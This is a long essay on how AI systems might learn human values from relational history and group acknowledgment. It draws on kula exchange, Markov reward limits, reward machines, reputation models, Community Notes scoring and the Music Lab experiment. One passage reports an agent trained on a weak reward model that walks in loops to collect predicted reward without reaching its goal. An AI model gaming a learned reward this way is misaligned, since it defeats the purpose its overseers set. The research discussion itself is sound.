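Graeber stresses that if a man gives food and later receives a shell, he gets back the value of the act of giving, not the value of the food. An observer who recorded only the handover of the shell would miss the meal that led to it, and wouldn't know who had held the shell before or where it went next. The observer would also miss most of the fame, which would come after the handover.

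Even the handover is easy to misread. Mosko's *Baloma*, a chapter based on sixteen years of fieldwork in the nearby Trobriand Islands, describes a host presenting a shell by throwing it forcefully to the ground. Mosko interprets this as the host sacrificing his own tie to the shell so that his partner can take it up, but a stranger might record it as an insult.

Mosko also counts more parties than Munn does. He argues that Trobrianders believe the spirits of their ancestors take part in each exchange, on both sides, and hold exchanges of their own with the same shells. Earlier anthropologists, following Bronisław Malinowski, had mostly treated kula as something that only living people do. A learner that leaves out the spirits will miss some of the parties for whom the giver thinks he is acting, and it can include them without deciding whether they exist.

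Rank matters more in Mosko's account too. Elsewhere in the region a man can win renown by performing well, but Trobriand chiefs inherit control of the best shells and the routes they travel. When a fleet comes home, its members display all their new shells in the name of one fleet master. At Omarakana, where Mosko worked, this has always been the paramount chief, so his name becomes attached to shells that other men obtained. This doesn't refute Munn, who was writing about a different island. But if a designer measured fame by the names attached to shells, the measure would be a poor guide to who had done the trading.

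### Two histories with the same ending

Gifts can also be hostile. Graeber mentions research on ancient Greece and modern Algeria in which people often gave gifts to crush a rival with generosity he could never match.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning cannot represent this difference because its reward function is Markov, which means that it scores the present situation and action without regard to how the situation came about. Reward models for robots and game-playing agents are usually Markov too. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most work assumes that people judge a sequence of behavior by adding up independent scores for its steps.

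Suppose Ana and Ben each start with one test phone, and consider two histories:

| | Repayment | Humiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Phones at the start | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |
| What happens first | Ben gives Ana his phone because she needs two for a test | Ben breaks his phone and tells a meeting that he needs nobody's help; Ana buys a second one |
| Phones now | Ana 2, Ben 0 | Ana 2, Ben 0 |
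| What Ana does | Gives Ben a phone in front of the maintainers | Gives Ben a phone in front of the maintainers |
| Phones at the end | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |
| Worth to Ana of giving, compared with keeping | +4 | −2 |

A reward function based only on the phones and the act must give both gifts the same score. Expected future rewards are also the same, because both histories leave the same holdings. Whatever scores the learner picks, it will advise Ana to give the phone in both cases or keep it in both, and it will be wrong in one of them.

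The learner would also misjudge how much Ana cares. Under the logit rule with β = 1, she gives Ben a phone 98% of the time in the first history and 12% of the time in the second. If both histories are equally common, the learner sees her give it 55% of the time and infers that giving it is worth only 0.2 more to her than keeping it. It therefore concludes that she is almost indifferent, when she has strong and opposite preferences in the two histories.

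An individualist can again treat "repaying Ben" and "showing Ben up" as different outcomes, but the learner can tell them apart only if somebody has recorded what happened before.

### What it costs to remember

We can fix this by adding the relevant history to the learner's description of the situation. For repayment, one bit would be enough, set to 1 if Ana owes Ben something and 0 if she doesn't. The reward can then depend on this bit, so it is Markov again.

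Recording who owes whom takes one bit for each ordered pair of people, because Ana may owe Ben, Ben may owe Ana, or both. A group of n people therefore needs n(n − 1) bits. Four people need 12 bits, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible situations. Ten people need 90 bits, which gives 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. These bits record only whether someone owes something, not how much, since when, or whether the other person agrees.

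The number of possible sequences of events soon becomes too large to store them all. If one of four people gives something to another on each of ten occasions, there are 12¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 62 billion. Obligations are a useful summary because many of these sequences leave the same people in debt.

A learner doesn't have to estimate a separate reward for each of the 10²⁷ situations either. It could assume that the reward for a gift from Ana to Ben depends only on the two obligations between them, which leaves four combinations in a group of any size. That assumption is reasonable for two people who lend each other phones, but it fails for kula, where a man may give a shell to one partner because of what a third man farther along the path has promised.

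### What a Markov reward can't express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) addresses part of this problem. It considers three ways to say what an agent should do: list the acceptable ways of behaving, rank the ways of behaving, or rank whole sequences of events. For each, it proves that some tasks exist that no Markov reward captures. One is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. If the learner knows only its present position, no reward makes the four ways of doing this better than every other way of behaving.

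Suppose, for example, that the project's next two releases should name Ana first once and Ben first once, in either order. A Markov reward gives a score to each name at each release, four scores in all. The two fair patterns together use each score once, and so do the two unfair patterns, in which one person comes first both times, so the two pairs have the same combined total. If both fair patterns tie for the highest total, both unfair ones must tie with them.

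Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in tiny environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and found that some were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried, so the problem isn't limited to contrived cases. But *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes clear that the limits hold for a given description of the situation. If the project adds one bit to the description to record who came first last time, an ordinary reward can require the other name to come first next time. The theorem is therefore a reason to improve the description rather than give up on rewards. Abel and colleagues doubted that it was reasonable to learn rewards based on the whole history, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length.

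### Learning which history matters

Since then, researchers have developed several ways to learn a summary of the past instead of writing one by hand. Some learn from people's judgments of whole sequences. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) assumes that a person watching a sequence has a hidden state. Each event updates that state, which affects how the person scores the next event. The hidden state could represent a preference for doing things in a certain order, or the person's mood. *Preference Transformer* (2023) lets the score of each step depend on earlier steps and gives some steps more weight than others, so a single critical event can dominate the judgment. Both ideas would suit a designer who could show maintainers a whole exchange between Ana and Ben and ask what they thought of it.

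*RLAF* (2025) generates preferences with an automaton, a fixed set of rules about the order of events, instead of collecting them from people. The learner then recovers a reward from these preferences. This is useful if someone already knows the rules, but it can't reveal which rules a group of maintainers follows.

Another approach is to infer a reward machine from behavior. A reward machine divides a task into stages. The same act can earn different rewards at different stages, and certain events move the agent from one stage to another. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer the stages without being told which events matter or how many stages there are, though they need an upper limit on the number. If an agent acts differently in the same situation after two different histories, the histories must have led to different stages.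 In both of our histories, Ana has two phones and Ben has none, yet she gives him a phone 98% of the time after one history and 12% after the other, so there must be at least two stages. A solver then looks for a machine that assigns the two histories in every such pair to different stages.

Shehab and colleagues prove that the learner never needs histories longer than the number of situations times the square of the maximum number of stages. For a grid of 16 squares and at most 4 stages, that is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. When a simulated robot patrolled four areas of such a grid in order, 9 steps were enough. But even these short histories produced about 414 million informative pairs, taking up nearly 25 gigabytes. They then had the learner choose which longer histories to ask about, preferring pairs on which the remaining candidate machines were evenly split. This reduced the storage for the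 pairs to about 0.15 gigabytes and halved the total running time, to about an hour.

The method is far from usable on a software project. With one stage for each combination of obligations among four people, the limit on history length would be about 17 million steps for every distinct arrangement of phones. Far fewer steps might be enough in practice, as they were for the robot. The larger difficulty is that the method assumes the learner knows how the agent would act after every history. The learner can watch a robot repeat its patrol thousands of times, but it will probably hear Ben announce only once that he needs nobody's help.

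Shehab and colleagues also point out that an agent may need memory either because its task depends on what has already happened or because the past is evidence about something it can't see. If Ana stops helping Ben after he breaks a promise, the broken promise may have changed what helping him is worth, or it may only have taught her that he is unreliable. Her behavior depends on history in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to observe how she treats someone who she knows is just as unreliable but who has never promised her anything.

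### How much history a reputation needs

Groups of people manage with much less history than this, partly because they use reputations. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others, and expect help from someone else in turn. The standard model is a donation game, in which a donor chooses whether to give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b.

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) describes the best-known early version. Each player has an image score that starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses. Players help anyone whose score meets their own threshold. In one simulation with 100 players, where helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1, everyone ended up helping all those with a score of at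 least 0. With occasional mutations, cooperation lasted for long periods but repeatedly collapsed and recovered, because players who helped indiscriminately became more common and allowed players who never helped to spread.

Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation requires the probability of knowing the recipient's score to exceed c/b, which is 10% with these numbers. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds a similar condition for agents that learn and discount the future by a factor γ. For these agents, the probability times γ must exceed c/b, so with γ = 0.9 the probability must be above 11%.

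The original image score is a running total. Many later models simplify it to "good" or "bad", based only on the last act. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) explains a flaw in both versions. If Ana refuses to help someone who never helps anyone, her own score falls just as it would if she had refused out of selfishness, so she has no incentive to refuse.

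More discriminating rules also consider the recipient's reputation. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four rules, which differ only in how they judge behavior toward someone with a bad reputation:

| What the donor does | Scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
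| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Schmid and colleagues report that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable and found none that used only the donor's act. Two stable rules also used the recipient's reputation, and six used both that and the donor's previous reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) identifies the first two as Simple Standing and Stern Judging. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) sets out the other six in full, including Standing. Under Standing, a person in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing and stay good, but a person already in bad standing who does the same stays bad.

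This is encouraging for a value learner because all eight rules need only the latest act and one bit for each person. For ten people, that means 10 bits, or 1,024 situations, instead of 10²⁷. Each person's bit sums up everything the group remembers about them. But it doesn't show who owes whom, so it can't replace a record of obligations where they matter.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. Suppose instead that two maintainers both use Stern Judging, but one wrongly believes that Ben ignored a colleague's request. When Ana helps Ben, one maintainer thinks better of her and the other thinks worse. When a third colleague then refuses to help Ana, they disagree about that colleague too. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how disagreements spread this way, and *Quantitative assessment can stabilize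 indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* notes that a population may split into groups that hardly cooperate with one another. Finer grades than "good" and "bad" help sustain cooperation, presumably because one misjudged act then changes an opinion only slightly.

If reputations are private, the learner has to store what each person thinks of every other person. For ten people, that takes 90 bits, the same number as storing the obligations.

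Secondhand information can be useful even when it is imperfect. In the simpler model that Schmid and colleagues analyze, relying on what people did to others makes cooperation easier to sustain than relying only on one's own dealings, as long as observers misread less than (1 − c/b)/2 of the acts they see, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If c is 1 and b is 3, the threshold is one act in three.

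These models show which rules could keep people cooperating, but not which rules people use. Glynatsi and colleagues consider human behavior largely consistent with the principles behind the eight rules, but describe the evidence as mixed on whether people accept that refusing to help someone in bad standing is justified. So a designer should estimate the rule from the group's own responses. The four rules in the table differ only in how often people approve of helping someone in bad standing and how often they approve of refusing. If the maintainers approved of helping in eight cases out of ten and of refusing in nine out of ten, their rule would be close to Simple Standing. But the designer could count those cases only if the record showed whether the person judging considered each recipient to be in good or bad standing at the time.

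### A usable record

A practical record has one entry for each event, in order, with six fields. The example is the gift that shows Ben up.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Everyone the participants regard as involved, including people who are absent or dead | Ana and Ben |
| Act | What happened and when, without interpretation | Ana hands Ben a phone at the March meeting |
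| Prior relation | Earlier entries that involve the parties, and what each believed they owed the other | Ben had said he needed no help; Ana thinks they are even, and Ben thinks she is competing with him |
| Witnesses | Who saw it, and who heard about it from whom | Two maintainers saw it; the users don't know |
| Response | What the parties and witnesses did next, including silence from people who knew | Ben leaves the phone on the table; one maintainer thanks Ana |
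| Later retelling | Who told the story to whom, and who got the credit | In May, a maintainer tells a newcomer that Ana rescued the release |

The record should attribute words such as "repayment" and "insult" to the person who used them, because Ana and Ben may disagree about whether they apply. A retelling should refer to the original entry but never overwrite it, or the learner could not notice that the credit had moved. In kula, most of the fame comes from the retelling.

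The idea behind reward machines can also be used to check the record. If people keep responding differently to entries that look the same, the record is probably missing something that matters to them. A few inconsistent responses are weak evidence of this, since people are inconsistent anyway, but a pattern is worth asking about.

Graeber argues that the history of a particular object or relationship is unique, and that nobody can build a general scale of value from things that happen once. No recording format removes this difficulty. The learner has to group events into kinds, such as gifts made in return for earlier ones, and every grouping discards something the participants might have cared about. The designer should therefore keep the original entries and let the participants correct the groups.

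Not everything needs an entry. Graeber suggests that one could rank the objects in any society by how much history they can accumulate, from crown jewels down to a gallon of motor oil. In Ana's project, the title of lead maintainer would rank near the top and a spelling correction near the bottom. Recording spelling corrections in six fields would take a lot of effort and reduce privacy while adding very little information.

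### Whose permission

Ana can agree to let the learner record her choices, but the entry above is also about Ben, and it is more embarrassing for him than for her. Removing his name wouldn't protect him, since anyone who was at the meeting would know who had refused help. Removing the whole relation would, but the entry would then show only that a phone changed hands.

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen made the general argument in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Privacy law mostly deals with what she calls the vertical relation, between a person and the organization that collects their data. But organizations collect data largely to learn about other people who resemble that person or are connected to them. Viljoen calls the relations between these people horizontal. One person can't consent for all the others, some of whom may not appear in the data at all, such as a future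 volunteer whom the learner judges by patterns it found in Ana and Ben. She concludes that the people affected need democratic institutions to decide together what an organization may collect and for what purpose.

The alternative, asking everyone in an entry for permission to include it, would lose many entries. If each person agrees 80% of the time, independently, both parties will agree to 64% of the entries. If two witnesses must agree as well, 41% remain. The missing entries wouldn't be random either. People are more likely to withhold a humiliation than a thank-you, so the project would look friendlier to the learner than it is.

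If the decision is collective, a majority of the maintainers could vote to record things that hurt only a few people. A reasonable compromise is for the whole group, including users whom the entries affect, to decide which kinds of events to record and what the learner may use them for, while each person keeps the right to withhold an entry about themselves. The learner should mark such entries as withheld, so that when Ben withholds one for privacy, it doesn't infer that nobody answered a gift.

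## Measure acknowledgment by a group

A record of who thanked Ana, and who saw them do it, still doesn't establish a group's opinion of her. Suppose the project has ten other members, who all privately admire her work but don't know that the others do. A learner that counts approvals gets ten out of ten. Yet no member would feel safe assuming that the rest agree, and Ana has no visible standing in the group. Then one member thanks her at a meeting and the others join in. The count is still ten, but her position has changed, because each member now knows that the others admire her work, and knows that they all know this.

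Acknowledgment is recognition expressed in this way, so that members of a group know that the others know of it. A designer can measure it by adding two questions to the usual one. The answers might look like this:

| Question to each member | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Do you admire Ana's work? | 10 say yes | 10 say yes |
| How many of the other nine do you think admire it? | 2 on average | 9 |
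| How many of the other nine know that you admire it? | 0 | 9 |

All these answers are still facts about individuals, as an individualist can point out. But a learner can't infer what members believe about one another from their opinions of Ana's work, however accurately it knows those opinions.

### Why it matters what others know

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people act together by producing common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge helps because people often want to do something only if others will too.

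Suppose a member gains 1 by speaking up for Ana as lead maintainer if most of the others do too, and loses 2 in embarrassment by speaking up alone. If the others will speak up with probability p, the expected gain is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. Before the meeting, all ten members want Ana in the role, but each puts p at about one half, so none of them speaks up.

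Now someone surveys the ten members, finds that all of them admire Ana, and emails the result to each member as a blind copy. Every member learns that the others admire her. But a member who thinks the others haven't seen the result will expect them to stay silent, and so will stay silent too. If the email shows all ten addresses, each member can see that the others received it and can expect them to speak up.

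A ceremony, like the visible address list, shows each person that others have received the same message. Chwe noted that people at many ceremonies sit in an inward-facing circle, so each can see the others paying attention. The ring of houses around a Kayapo plaza may help people see one another in the same way. Repetition in ritual speech also assures each listener that the others have heard it. Chwe also found that American advertisers paid more per viewer for popular television programs when selling things people like to have in common with others. This fits the theory, although advertisers could also be paying extra to reach people who rarely watch television.

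Public acknowledgment can be insincere. Members may applaud Ana out of politeness, so that everyone knows that everyone clapped without knowing who admires her. A learner therefore needs to know how many members privately admire her as well as how many publicly acknowledge her, but most signals available in practice mix the two.

### Upvotes

Kawin Ethayarajh, Yejin Choi and Swabha Swayamdipta introduced the Stanford Human Preferences dataset in 2022. It turns votes on the discussion site Reddit into training data for reward models. Each of its 385,000 entries contains a question or request, two replies, and a label for the reply that users preferred, meaning the one with the higher score. A later version has 4.8 million pairs and adds votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

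Early replies have longer to collect votes, so the dataset includes a pair only if the higher-scoring reply came later. If one reply was posted at 10:00 and has a score of 50, and another was posted at noon and has 80, users apparently preferred the later one. If the scores were reversed, the researchers would leave the pair out, because the earlier reply might have scored higher only because it had more time to collect votes.

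A visible score comes close to acknowledgment, since readers can see it and know that others can too. But the label records only which score was higher. It also doesn't show who voted, or whether they had already seen the score. A Reddit score is roughly upvotes minus downvotes, so 80 could mean 80 people in favor and none against, or 400 in favor and 320 against. The timing rule doesn't stop early votes from influencing later ones, because a late reply that happens to get a few quick votes can move up the page, where more people will read it and vote.

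### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, keeps more of this information. Contributors write short notes to correct misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Since July 2025, outside developers' AI systems have also been able to write notes, but people still rate them. The system favors notes that people with opposing views find helpful.

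It does this by predicting every rating. For rater u and note n, the predicted rating is

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u)·f(n)

As *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains, μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i(u) is this rater's own tendency to do so. f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program estimates from the ratings. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) identifies it as the term that the publication rule uses.

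Suppose 80 users and 20 maintainers rate two statements for the project's release page. All the users rate "Ben saved the release" helpful (1) and all the maintainers rate it unhelpful (0), so its average is 0.8. "Ana's repair stopped the crashes" averages 0.7 in each group. Suppose also that μ + i(u) is 0.2 for everyone, and that f(u) is +1 for users and −1 for maintainers. For Ben's statement, i(n) + f(n) must be 0.8 and i(n) − f(n) must be −0.2, so i(n) is 0.3 and f(n) is 0.5. For Ana's statement, i(n) is 0.5 and f(n) is 0. Ranking by i(n) therefore puts Ana's statement first, even though Ben's has the higher average.

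The system currently publishes a note only if i(n) is at least 0.40, f(n) is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some further conditions are met. Ana's statement would meet both numerical requirements and Ben's would meet neither. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that about 9% of notes are published, on average 26 hours after the post.

The real calculation also pulls scores toward zero, as if each note had about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. Let r be the average of what is left of a note's ratings after subtracting the other terms. With k ratings,

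i(n) = r × k / (k + 8.97)

A favorable rating can lower a note's score. A note with r = 0.6 scores only 0.32 after 10 ratings and just reaches 0.40 after 18. If a nineteenth rater likes the note mildly, leaving 0.2 after the subtraction, its score falls to 0.39 and it no longer qualifies.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met all the core requirements except the one on i(n). About a third of them would have qualified if they had kept receiving similar ratings, but 44% of the older notes in this group received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day. A low score may therefore mean only that few people looked at the note. A learner that took it as disapproval would repeat the mistake of treating Ana's unnoticed repair as worthless.

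Since late 2025, X has used a second scoring model that publishes some notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its support is at least as strong on eight measures as that of several notes the system has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule selected 75% of the notes that X's system published, plus 35,945 others. It would have published the notes selected by both a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Raters sampled from the population graded the additional notes about as highly as those that only X's system had published.

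The score i(n) measures approval from both sides, not acknowledgment. Acknowledgment begins when X publishes the note, because readers then see it and know that others see it too. The method also misses value that only one side can judge. If only maintainers understand why a specialized repair was hard, the users' indifference will keep its score low, even though the maintainers may be the audience that matters.

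### Punishment and praise as training data

Some researchers have trained artificial agents directly on public approval and disapproval. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated societies in which an agent can punish another nearby by zapping it with a beam. All agents receive a record of every time one agent could have zapped another, including what the potential punisher had observed and whether it fired.

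Each agent uses these records to train a classifier that sorts behavior as approved or disapproved. Each agent also has a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes. Patterns of disapproval that arise by chance early in training then grow stronger because agents copy one another. In two games where everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to leave the work to others, these agents free-rode less and earned more.

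Of these methods, this one is the closest to learning from acknowledgment. The agents have common knowledge of which events count as punishment, and they all see every case. But a group can settle on a useless or harmful norm in the same way as a good one, which Vinitsky and colleagues consider realistic. An agent that has learned what its society punishes therefore still doesn't know whether the behavior is bad for anyone.

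The method also counts every decision not to punish as approval. In the paper's comparison with driving, each moment when a driver could honk at you and doesn't counts as approval. In Ana's project, the method would record ten approvals for a repair that nobody had noticed. A designer could correct this by counting silence only from people who knew about the repair, which requires the list of witnesses from the relational history. The 2025 Clean Up study described earlier instead put concern for reputation directly into the agents' rewards, so they didn't have to learn a norm from punishments.

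People keep many of their values once nobody is there to approve. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models how this might happen. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. It receives a small penalty for each step and a large reward from a caregiver whenever it reaches a green square. When the caregiver leaves after 6,000 rounds, an ordinary learning agent soon stops going to the square, because walking there now brings only penalties.

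A second agent uses the caregiver's rewards to train a model that predicts them. Its total reward at each step is

R(environment) + P × R(caregiver) + (1 − P) × R(model)

where P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterward. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training with one obstacle, it also continued to improve on grids with five. In another version, the caregiver rewarded it only when a second agent reached the square, which couldn't happen until the first agent had moved a boulder out of the way. It went on helping after the caregiver left.

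When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops that earned high predicted reward without reaching the square. A learner that stops listening to Ana's colleagues too soon could go wrong similarly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also warn that a caregiver who praised the agent for moving the boulder, rather than for the other agent's success, might teach it that moving boulders was the goal.

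The agent learns one caregiver's approval, so the experiment does not represent a group whose members know one another's opinions. Adding up rewards from Ana's ten colleagues would not be enough to represent such a group, because ten private smiles could give the same total as a public thank-you.

### Asking which values are wiser

Another option is to ask a group to judge values instead of particular acts, as in the graph of values described earlier. Its creators, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, call it a moral graph. They tried it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* with 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions for the AI interview, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

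GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote short stories about fictional people who had moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three of these stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes for a given kind of situation, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which following the arrows led back to the starting value.

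Afterward, participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. About 89% thought theirs had been placed fairly, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. This gave them some knowledge of what the group thought, but each person learned it alone on a website and, as with the blind-copied email, could not see what the others had learned.

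A group can endorse a standard before anyone notices the work that meets it, which helps in Ana's case. Her colleagues might agree that preventing crashes is wiser than responding quickly to complaints. A learner could then apply that judgment to a repair nobody had seen, but it would still need evidence that the repair prevented a crash.

But the agreement may partly come from the stories themselves. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a persuasive story could sway all its readers the same way. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using real people's accounts of how their values changed. Edelman has since helped develop the "thick models of value" described earlier.

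### Groups assembled from individuals

The newest methods for learning values explicitly rely on the choices of individuals. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value means from how much a particular person cares about it. The learner first uses experts' comparisons to work out how well each option serves each value. It then observes a person's choices and finds the weights for these values that best explain them.

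In their example, a driver compares a short route through a congested city center with a longer highway route. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency matters twice as much to the driver, the totals are 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so the driver takes the highway even though it scores worse on efficiency. For sequences of actions, the method adds up the scores for each step, so it can't represent the difference between Ana's two gifts unless the description of each step includes the gifts' history.

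An earlier study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), extended this approach to whole societies. It used the choices of 388 Swiss train travelers, who each picked between two routes nine times. The method sorts people into groups, fits one set of weights to each group, reassigns people to the group that fits them best, and repeats. A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of choices, and three sets matched 84.5%. About 262 travelers cared mostly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. Business travelers were much more common in the group that cared about time. The method hadn't used the purpose of the trip, so this suggests that the groups reflect real differences between travelers.

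Using three groups instead of one improves the fit modestly, and adding groups tends to improve it anyway. The researchers, not the travelers, defined the "socially agreed" meanings of the three values. They defined comfort, for example, by the number of changes and the time between trains. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't explain how a group comes to agree on what counts as comfortable, which an anthropologist would ask first.

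*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to sequences of actions by simulated firefighters and drivers. On comparisons it hadn't trained on, the method matched 97% of the firefighters' preferences and 91% of the drivers'. It found four or five groups of firefighters where the simulation had five, but only four to six groups of drivers where the simulation had 14.

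A designer could use these methods to discover that people on Ana's project have quite different priorities, which an average would hide. But the methods define the value system of a society as a set of individual preferences grouped by similarity. If all ten of Ana's colleagues privately prefer maintenance to presentation, such a method puts them in one group and fits their preferences perfectly. It would give the same result after the public thank-you, because their preferences haven't changed.

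Graeber complained that economics combines a very simple model of human nature with mathematics that outsiders can rarely criticize, and Smart and colleagues make the same complaint about alignment research. This is only partly fair to the work on value systems, which states its assumptions openly, including the assumption that people share an understanding of what each value means. A designer can therefore see exactly where acknowledgment would have to be added.

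### When the same songs succeed and fail

Suppose the designer has measured acknowledgment well and found that the whole project publicly admires Ana. An experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, published in *Science* in 2006, gives a good reason to doubt that her work was bound to earn this admiration.

The researchers built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose which songs to play, rated each from one to five stars, and could then download it. They were randomly assigned to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social condition, they also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

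The social condition had eight groups, which the researchers called worlds. Every world began with no downloads, and its members saw only the downloads made in their own world. All the worlds had the same songs, and random assignment gave them the same kinds of listeners. Any large difference between them had to come from the order in which people arrived and what they did after seeing one another's choices.

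Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. One version showed the songs in a randomly ordered grid with download counts beside them. The other listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

The experiment measured how much a song's success varied by averaging the differences in its share of downloads between all pairs of worlds. If a song had shares of 5%, 2% and 2% in three worlds, the differences would be 3, 3 and 0 points, for an average of 2. Success varied more between the social worlds than between groups of independent listeners. It was also more unequal in the social worlds, with popular songs taking a larger share and unpopular ones a smaller share. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked the songs by downloads.

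Quality still mattered, if we measure it by a song's popularity among independent listeners. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro. Independent listeners ranked it 26th out of 48, but it came first in one social world and 40th in another.

One group's acknowledgment is only one of several outcomes that the same process could have produced. Someone who had seen only the world where "Lockdown" came first would have had a complete and accurate record of its success, but would probably have attributed that success to something in the song.

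More data from the same group doesn't help, as a simple model shows. Suppose Ana's repair and Ben's video are equally good, and each of ten users thanks one of them. If the users choose independently, a split of 9–1 or 10–0 in either direction happens only 2% of the time. Now suppose each user can see the earlier thanks and chooses Ana with probability

(thanks to Ana so far + 1) / (all thanks so far + 2)

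After three thanks for Ana and one for Ben, the next user chooses Ana with probability 4/6, or 67%. Under this rule, all eleven possible splits of ten thanks are equally likely, so there is a 36% chance that one person receives at least nine. Over thousands of users, Ana's share stabilizes, but it could stabilize at any value. The learner would then know precisely how this group had divided its thanks, but that wouldn't help it predict how another group would have divided them.

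The experiment is a limited model of Ana's project because the listeners were strangers, many of them teenagers, and little depended on their choices. Maintainers who have worked together for years may know enough about good code to resist being swayed by a visible count. But they may also care much more about agreeing with one another, so the effect could be smaller or larger among them.

### Separate groups, and private judgments first

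Music Lab suggests that designers should observe several separate groups and record people's independent judgments before they can see anyone else's. In the simple model, the share that goes to Ana in one large group typically differs from the true even split by about 29 percentage points. Averaging eight separate groups reduces the typical difference to about 10 points, which adding more users to a single group would not do.

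Community Notes provides evidence for recording judgments early. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 43,782 notes published by mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes received many ratings once they were visible. Ratings from contributors with views like the writer's became more supportive, while ratings from those with opposing views became more negative. Some of this change may come from new raters rather than people changing their minds, but either way the later ratings measure something different from the earlier ones.

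Even ratings that people make before publication may not be fully independent. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), contributors who rate a note helpful may get negative feedback if the system later classifies it as unhelpful. That gives them some reason to guess what others will say. A designer who wants independent judgments shouldn't reward people for matching the final result.

For the next release of Ana's software, the designer could proceed as follows:

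1. Ask each user privately to rate the repair and the video, before showing any totals or comments.
2. Assign the users at random to eight discussion threads, each with its own visible count of thanks.
3. After a week, ask everyone to rate the work again and to estimate how many others in their thread admire it.
4. Compare the private ratings with the public thanks, within each thread and between threads.

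If the private ratings favor the repair and people in all eight threads thank Ana, her work probably earned the thanks. If the private ratings are similar but people in three threads celebrate Ana and people in five celebrate Ben, the difference probably comes from who spoke first. The estimates in step 3 show whether people know what others in their thread think, which the count of thanks alone doesn't show.

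An anthropologist might object that averaging over eight threads produces the opinion of a group that doesn't exist. If the actual project makes Ben lead maintainer, he holds the title regardless of what seven other versions of the project would have done. The learner should therefore keep both the actual outcome, which shows who has standing now, and the comparison between groups, which shows how much of that standing the work would probably earn again.

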